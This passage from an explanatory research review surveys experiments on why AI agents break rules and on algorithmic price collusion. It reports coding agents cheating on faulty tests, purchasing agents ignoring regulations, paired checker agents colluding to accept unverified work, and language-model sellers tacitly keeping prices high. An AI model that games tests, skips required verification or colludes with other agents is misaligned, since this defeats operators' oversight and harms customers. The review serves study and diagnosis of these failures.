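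In Vaid's experiments, a warning reduced cheating much more when a teammate's cheat had no label than when it was marked as accepted. The warning was a chat message from an honest agent that named the faulty test and the rule. With this warning, 20% of agents cheated when the teammate's cheat had no label, and 82% cheated when it was marked as accepted. In other experiments without a warning, the rates were about 64% and 96%.

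Okamoto, Erol and Erol (2026), in *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?*, found that the effect of a fine can depend on how a rule is worded. They tested 12 models as purchasing assistants for a company. A regulation favoured certified suppliers, which cost nearly twice as much as the others. The prompt either commanded the agent to use certified suppliers or merely informed it of the regulation, and in some versions it mentioned a small, unlikely fine. Two models chose certified suppliers this often:

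| Model | Command, no fine | Command, small fine | Information, no fine | Information, small fine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100% | 34% | 40% | 10% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 100% | 100% | 60% | 8% |

The fine did not change Grok's compliance when the prompt gave a command, but cut it by 52 points when the prompt only gave information. An experimenter who tested the fine only with the command would have concluded that it had no effect on Grok. Each figure comes from at most 25 runs, so differences of a few points mean nothing, but the 52-point drop is much larger. When Grok read that another company had been fined, its compliance in the last column rose from 8% to 92%. The tests used single agents, so they don't show what a group would do.

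### Rules of exchange and rules for agents online

*Artificial Institutions* (Chupilkin, 2026) tested rules that govern a whole group. Four buyer agents and four seller agents traded under five sets of market rules, while their private values, costs and goals stayed the same. In the call market, everyone submitted a sealed price and a program matched buyers with sellers. Agents captured 88.6% of the possible gains from trade under these rules, compared with 56.4% when random pairs bargained.

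Those averages combine models that responded very differently. In a continuous double auction, agents arrive one at a time and can accept an offer or post one. Switching from the call market to this auction lowered efficiency from 100% to 35.2% for Gemini, but raised it from 63.8% to 81.4% for Claude Sonnet. Whether the auction rules help or harm therefore depends on the model. Chupilkin ran ten separate markets for each combination and treated the market, not the trader, as the unit when estimating uncertainty.

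A rule can also appear not to matter because groups do badly under every version of it. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes groups of agents that spent 12 hours building a fantasy game. Some groups received a list of team roles, some had a chief executive, and others were only told to work together. The games were bad in all three cases, so comparing them could hardly show whether better organisation helped. Changing the model, however, clearly changed how the agents shared and combined their code.

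Testing rules on a live platform is harder. In *Behavioral Determinants of Deployed AI Agents in Social Networks*, Wilson, Dang and colleagues (2026) put 13 agents on Moltbook for a week and varied their personality files, models and operating rules. Personality had the largest effect on length, from 9 words per contribution to 261, though the tersest agent had instructions to speak rarely. Four of the agents combined high or low autonomy with or without memory. They took part in this many communities:

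| | With memory | Without memory |
|---|---|---|
| High autonomy | 8 | 5 |
| Low autonomy | 4 | 11 |

At face value, the results show that removing memory narrows the interests of a highly autonomous agent and broadens those of a less autonomous one. Wilson and colleagues suggest that one agent visited 11 communities because, without memory, it formed no habits. But the other agent without memory visited only five.

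The bigger problem is that each combination had only one agent, so its roughly 400 sessions can't show how much two agents with identical settings would have differed. The comparisons with the standard agent also changed more than intended. For instance, the agents that ran on other models received a differently worded prompt at the start of each session, so a difference from the standard agent could be due to the model or the prompt.

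### Explaining an event outside the laboratory

Suppose an operator discovers that a lone coding agent cheated last month and that its instructions contained Vaid's sentence about acceptance. In the experiments, 44% of lone agents cheated with the sentence and 7% without it. So at most 7 of every 44 agents that cheated with the sentence would have cheated anyway, and at least 84% would not have cheated without it. Rule A by itself raised cheating only from 4% to 6%, so the same calculation gives a minimum of only a third.

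That reasoning holds only if last month's agent would have cheated at about the same rates as the agents in the experiments. The model, the task and the other instructions all affect those rates, as the interactions above show. Running the experiment on the system that failed, with the instructions it had at the time, is therefore much more reliable.

In July 2025, an update to xAI's chatbot Grok restored old instructions and was live for 16 hours, according to Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'*. The Grok team's statement, quoted by Willison (2025), traces the chatbot's offensive replies to three lines of instructions identified through experiments. These lines told Grok to be blunt without fear of offending people, to match the tone of the post it was answering, and to reply like an engaging human. The statement doesn't give results for each line with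 and without the others, so it doesn't establish whether all three were necessary.

Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* shows how such a search can miss a cause. Users of its coding agent had complained of worse results. One of three causes was an instruction to keep answers short, which lowered coding quality in combination with other prompt changes. Weeks of tests before its release had found no harm. Anthropic later removed lines from the prompt to measure the effect of each, used a broader set of tests, and found a 3% drop on one test. Another cause was a bug that made the agent forget its earlier reasoning. An unrelated change to the display hid the bug in most command-line sessions, so staff found it harder to reproduce what users saw.

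Removing a suspected cause from a group that has already changed can also give the wrong answer, as Cahyono (2026), in *Sticky Collusion*, found with pairs of agents that checked each other's work. The rules allowed an agent to accept work only after reading its partner's full log, which was too long to send. A reward nevertheless encouraged acceptance, and the pairs learned to accept unverified work. Cahyono saved 15 such histories for each of three models and continued each one under different conditions. Both agents accepted unverified work in this share of the later episodes:

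| Change to the saved history | GPT-6-Luna | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite |
|---|---|---|---|
| None: the reward continues | 83% | 100% | 100% |
| Agents told that the reward has stopped | 56% | 100% | 97% |
| Reward stopped and both memories wiped | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The reward started the habit, since pairs that had never received a reward didn't develop it. The agents' memory then kept the habit going, so an operator who only stopped the reward might wrongly conclude that it had never mattered much. To find out what started a behaviour, an operator has to run the comparison with fresh agents or from a copy saved before the behaviour began.

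## Why do pricing algorithms settle on high prices?

When two rival sellers let learning programs set their prices, the prices often settle well above the competitive level, although nobody told the programs to cooperate. Economists can measure the excess exactly in a simulated market, but they disagree about its cause. The programs may have learned to punish each other's price cuts, as members of a cartel do, or they may have failed to learn that undercutting would raise their profits. The right response depends on the cause, because a regulator might have to stop programs from punishing price cuts, whereas failed learning may disappear when firms adopt better programs.

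### Forcing a price cut

Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, simulated two sellers with similar products that each cost 1 to make. In every period, both sellers choose one of 15 prices at the same time. With 100 potential customers, the study's demand formula gives these profits:

| A's price | B's price | A's profit | B's profit |
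|---|---|---|---|
| 1.47 | 1.47 | 22 | 22 |
| 1.92 | 1.92 | 34 | 34 |
| 1.66 | 1.92 | 41 | 20 |
| 1.66 | 1.47 | 19 | 30 |

At the competitive price of 1.47, neither seller gains by changing only its own price. A monopolist that owned both would charge 1.92. At that price, seller A can gain 7 by cutting to 1.66. But if the cut sets off a price war that brings both sellers down to 1.47 for even one period, A loses 12. The threat of brief retaliation can therefore be enough to keep prices high.

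The sellers used Q-learning, a simple form of reinforcement learning. Each keeps a table of estimates Q(s, a), the total future profit from charging price a when the last period's two prices were s. After each period it updates one entry:

Q(s, a) ← (1 − α) Q(s, a) + α [ profit + δ × (highest Q in the new situation) ]

Here α is the speed of learning and δ is the weight the seller gives to the next period's profit. A seller usually charges the price with the highest estimate but sometimes explores by picking a price at random. Exploration fades to zero over time.

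Calvano and colleagues measured the sellers' profits on a scale where 0% is the competitive profit and 100% is the monopoly profit. Across 10,000 combinations of learning and exploration settings, profits ended up between 70% and 90%.

To find out why neither seller undercuts the other, the researchers waited until prices had settled, then forced one seller to cut its price for one period to the level that would earn it the most in that period. Both sellers then carried on with the policies they had learned. The rival responded by cutting its own price. From a starting price of 1.78, for example, it typically dropped to about 1.54. Prices usually returned to their old level within five to seven periods. The forced cut lowered the first seller's long-run profit by 3 to 4% on average and was unprofitable in more than 95% of cases.

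The test goes beyond the price curve because the curve contains only the prices the sellers settled on. If a threat keeps both sellers from cutting their prices, the curve can't show how either would respond to a cut.

Calvano and colleagues also removed two things that a threat of punishment depends on, memory and patience. Sellers with no memory of past prices can't punish a price cut, and impatient sellers aren't deterred by punishment. Without memory, the extra profit was small. When the researchers made sellers less patient by lowering δ to 0.35, it fell to 16%, of which up to 12 points could be due to the coarse list of prices. The result without memory has another possible explanation, because removing memory also shrinks the table from 3,375 entries to 15. If exploration lasts as long, each entry is updated far more often, so the sellers may have priced competitively because they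 learned better. Lowering δ leaves the table the same size, but the researchers note that it also changes the effective speed of learning.

### High prices from poor learning

Sellers may get stuck at high prices even when they can't punish each other. Suppose seller A, which has no memory, earns 19 by charging 1.66 while seller B charges 1.47. Later, both happen to charge 1.92 and earn 34 each. A's table now rates 1.92 above 1.66, although 1.66 would earn 41 against B's new price. The estimate for 1.66 is out of date because B has changed its price, a side effect of co-adaptation. A would have to try 1.66 again to correct the estimate, but it never does so once exploration has faded.

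Abada, Lambin and Tchakarov (2024), in *Collusion by mistake*, analysed two memoryless Q-learners in a prisoner's dilemma. Under simplifying assumptions, they showed that the learners can get trapped in cooperation if exploration fades too quickly, but not if it continues at a constant rate. They then simulated a market of sellers with memory, varied the final exploration rate from 0.1% to 10%, and found that the sellers cooperated less when they explored more. Some more advanced learning algorithms didn't settle on cooperation, and one of them consistently earned more than Q-learning when the two competed.

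But more exploration could also prevent sellers from learning to punish, because random price changes make a rival's behaviour harder to learn. The simulation result is consistent with both explanations. Calvano and colleagues had found that profits tended to be highest when exploration was extensive, but they varied how slowly exploration faded to zero, while the other study varied the level at which it ended.

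In response to earlier studies of failed learning, Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2023) had already argued in *Algorithmic collusion* that high prices can come from either genuine collusion, which punishment sustains, or spurious collusion, in which sellers are missing a chance to earn more. They simulated memoryless sellers of identical products that cost 1 to make and for which customers would pay up to 2. Prices ended well above cost when the sellers started with unrealistically high estimates of their earnings and tried each price until it earned less than expected. When the sellers explored at random instead, prices fell to about 1.07, the lowest option above cost. Patient sellers that had memory and explored at random earned over 80% of monopoly profits and punished price cuts that the researchers forced on a rival.

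In *Artificial Collusion* (2022), Den Boer, Meylahn and Schinkel saw no immediate reason for alarm. In the version published in 2026, they accept that Q-learning can reach collusive equilibria, but only on timescales too long to matter to a firm. The sellers must also use the same algorithm with the same settings and start at the same moment, even though the first alternative pricing rule they tried did better. They argue that firms would probably need an explicit agreement to synchronise so closely. This objection is about whether such collusion would occur in practice, so it would still apply even if punishment explained every high price in the simulations.

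*Misspecified Estimate-then-Optimize Leads to Supra-Competitive Prices* (2026) proves that sellers can also end up with high prices if they estimate demand from their own past prices and sales and ignore their rivals. If rivals tend to cut prices at the same time, a seller's own cuts seem to attract few customers, so it concludes that low prices are unprofitable. The obvious remedy is to include rivals' prices in the estimate, but that would not help where sellers keep prices high by threatening to retaliate against price cuts.

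### Does the response to a price cut deter anyone?

Lopes de Moraes and De Losso (2026), in *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence*, repeated the forced price cut on 1,024 pairs of Q-learners and confirmed the original pattern. The rival's price fell in 1,013 pairs, and prices returned to their earlier pattern in 1,006. Further tests, with learning switched off, made the pattern look less like deliberate punishment:

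- **Forced price rises:** when one seller raised its price to the monopoly level, the rival's price fell in 960 pairs, much as it did after a cut.
- **Other starting prices:** in 914 pairs, every possible combination of prices led back to the same place. The return to high prices would therefore have followed any disturbance.
- **Better deviations:** the one-period cut lost money in 92% of pairs, but the most profitable deviation raised a seller's profit by 17.5% on average.
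- **New partners:** when sellers from different pairs met, the excess of prices over the competitive level shrank by 80%.

The third test is the strongest evidence against the punishment account, because a threat can't explain high prices if a seller could profit by ignoring it. The other tests are less decisive. Calvano and colleagues (2023) had already discussed punishment of price rises, which they found puzzling but compatible with genuine collusion. They had also seen most pairs return from every starting point, and took this to mean that the sellers restart cooperation after a price war. Members of two human cartels with different agreed prices would also fail to coordinate with new partners at first.

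In the 2020 study, neither seller could improve on its strategy at the settled prices in about half of the runs. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso found that at least one seller could gain in all but one of their pairs, which is hard to reconcile with the earlier result. They don't dispute the 2020 figure, and the difference may come from the training or from how the two studies measured the gain. Only five additional pairs used a training procedure close to the 2020 study's.

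Newer studies also give evidence that pricing algorithms punish price cuts. *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing* (2026) found this punishment in every simulation that reached equilibrium play. *Algorithmic and Human Collusion* (2025) studied a simpler market, where the learned strategies could be interpreted directly. The most successful programs repeated what had worked and switched when it stopped working, a rule that punishes price cuts.

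The dispute affects proposed remedies. *Mitigating Retaliatory Algorithmic Collusion in Repeated Games* (2026) describes a method that detects and removes the punishment that keeps prices high, and cites the 2020 experiment as evidence that such punishment exists. If poor exploration is the cause, there may be no punishment to remove. Abada and Lambin (2020) instead suggest that a regulator could intervene while the programs are still learning.

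### Language-model sellers

Sellers that run on language models don't need hundreds of thousands of periods of practice to settle on high prices. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) put pairs of GPT-4 agents in almost the same market for 300 periods. Each agent saw prices and its own sales and profits from the last 100 periods, and wrote plans for its next turn. The agents could communicate only through their prices.

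The researchers compared two prompts. In both, they told agents to maximise long-run profit and explore different strategies. In the first, they repeated the profit goal and warned against undermining profitability. In the second, they encouraged risky exploration and mentioned that a lower price usually sells more. Over 21 runs each, prices ended above the competitive level with both prompts, but the first led to clearly higher prices and near-monopoly profits.

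So the wording affects prices, but this comparison can't distinguish between the two accounts. Agents with the first prompt may have given more weight to the risk of retaliation, or they may have tried fewer price cuts because the prompt discouraged costly experiments. They could already predict that lower prices sell more, since they consistently gave that answer when asked.

Fish and colleagues then searched the agents' plans for mentions of price wars. Of 88,419 sentences, 239 mentioned one, and nearly all of these were about avoiding it. About 60% of the 239 came from agents with the first prompt. Written plans may not reveal the real reasons for an action, so the researchers also tested whether such sentences affected prices. They returned to an early period of a run, replaced an agent's plan with a sentence about avoiding price wars, erased its other notes, and let it choose a price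 again.

Prices rose by 0.039 on average, compared with a gap of 0.45 between the competitive and monopoly prices. Erasing the notes could have contributed to the rise. But when the researchers erased the notes and inserted a sentence about undercutting instead, prices fell by 0.038. Both treatments erased the notes, so the difference of 0.077 between them must come from the sentences. Text expressing concern about price wars can therefore raise prices, but the test covered only periods 2 to 13, so it doesn't show how much such text contributes to the high prices at the end of a run.

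The price records contain only weak signs that the agents punish price cuts. With the first prompt, a rival's price cut of 0.10 predicted a cut of about 0.01 in the agent's next price, and with the second prompt only 0.002. If the response were proportional for large cuts, a seller that lowered its price from 1.92 to 1.66 would see its rival cut by only about 0.03, which would hardly deter it. The agents may react more strongly to large cuts, which could be tested by forcing one agent to make a large cut. The small correlation could also arise without any reaction, for example if both agents' prices drifted in the same direction.

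In a version of the second prompt, the researchers told agents to prefer earlier profits to later ones, which should lower prices by making future punishment matter less. The average price barely changed, from 1.689 to 1.685, and the agents' plans mentioned price wars more often. Newer models don't necessarily avoid high prices either. In February 2026, GPT-5.2 agents with the first prompt charged 1.79 on average.

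Prices also depend on how many sellers there are and what kind of agents they use. In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026), two patient language-model agents charged about 22% more than the competitive price. Three agents charged 36% more, but five charged only 3% more. When language-model agents faced Q-learners, prices stayed near the competitive level. Testing one firm's agent against copies of itself could therefore produce a very different result from the actual market.

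### Evidence from a real market

Calvano and colleagues (2023) note that studies of real markets, such as German petrol stations and Amazon, typically can't identify the mechanism behind high prices. Investigators can't order a firm to cut its price to see what happens, but they can look for events that come close:

| Event | If punishment keeps prices high | If sellers have failed to learn |
|---|---|---|
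| One seller cuts its price for a while to clear excess stock | Rivals retaliate, and the cut costs it more than it gains | The cut raises its overall profit |
| A seller with a better algorithm enters the market | Undercutting doesn't pay, so it also charges high prices | It undercuts the others and gains |
| A seller loses its feed of rivals' prices for a long time | Prices fall, because cuts are harder to detect and punish | Prices change little |

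The event must directly affect only one seller, because if wholesale costs fall for everyone, all sellers may cut their prices without any retaliation. Investigators should also compare cuts of different sizes and lengths, since Lopes de Moraes and De Losso found that a one-period cut usually lost money while a better-planned deviation was profitable.

Pricing programs that still explore provide a better source of evidence, because they change some prices at random. If a firm records which changes were random, investigators can treat them as small experiments and check how rivals responded and whether the cuts paid. They could ask firms to keep:

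- each version of the program, with its learned values, exploration settings and training records
- the information behind each price, including rivals' prices and any estimate of demand
- a note of whether the program chose the price as the best option, picked it at random, or had it overridden by staff
- for language models, the exact model version, the full prompts and the written plans

Calvano and colleagues (2020) propose that agencies and courts subpoena pricing programs and test them in a simulation of the market. Investigators who had every seller's program could force price cuts and search for the most profitable deviation. If they had only one program, they could see how it responds to a rival's price cut, but not whether that response would deter its actual rivals. A firm that rents a language model may not be able to keep a copy, so investigators would have to test it before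 the provider withdraws that version.
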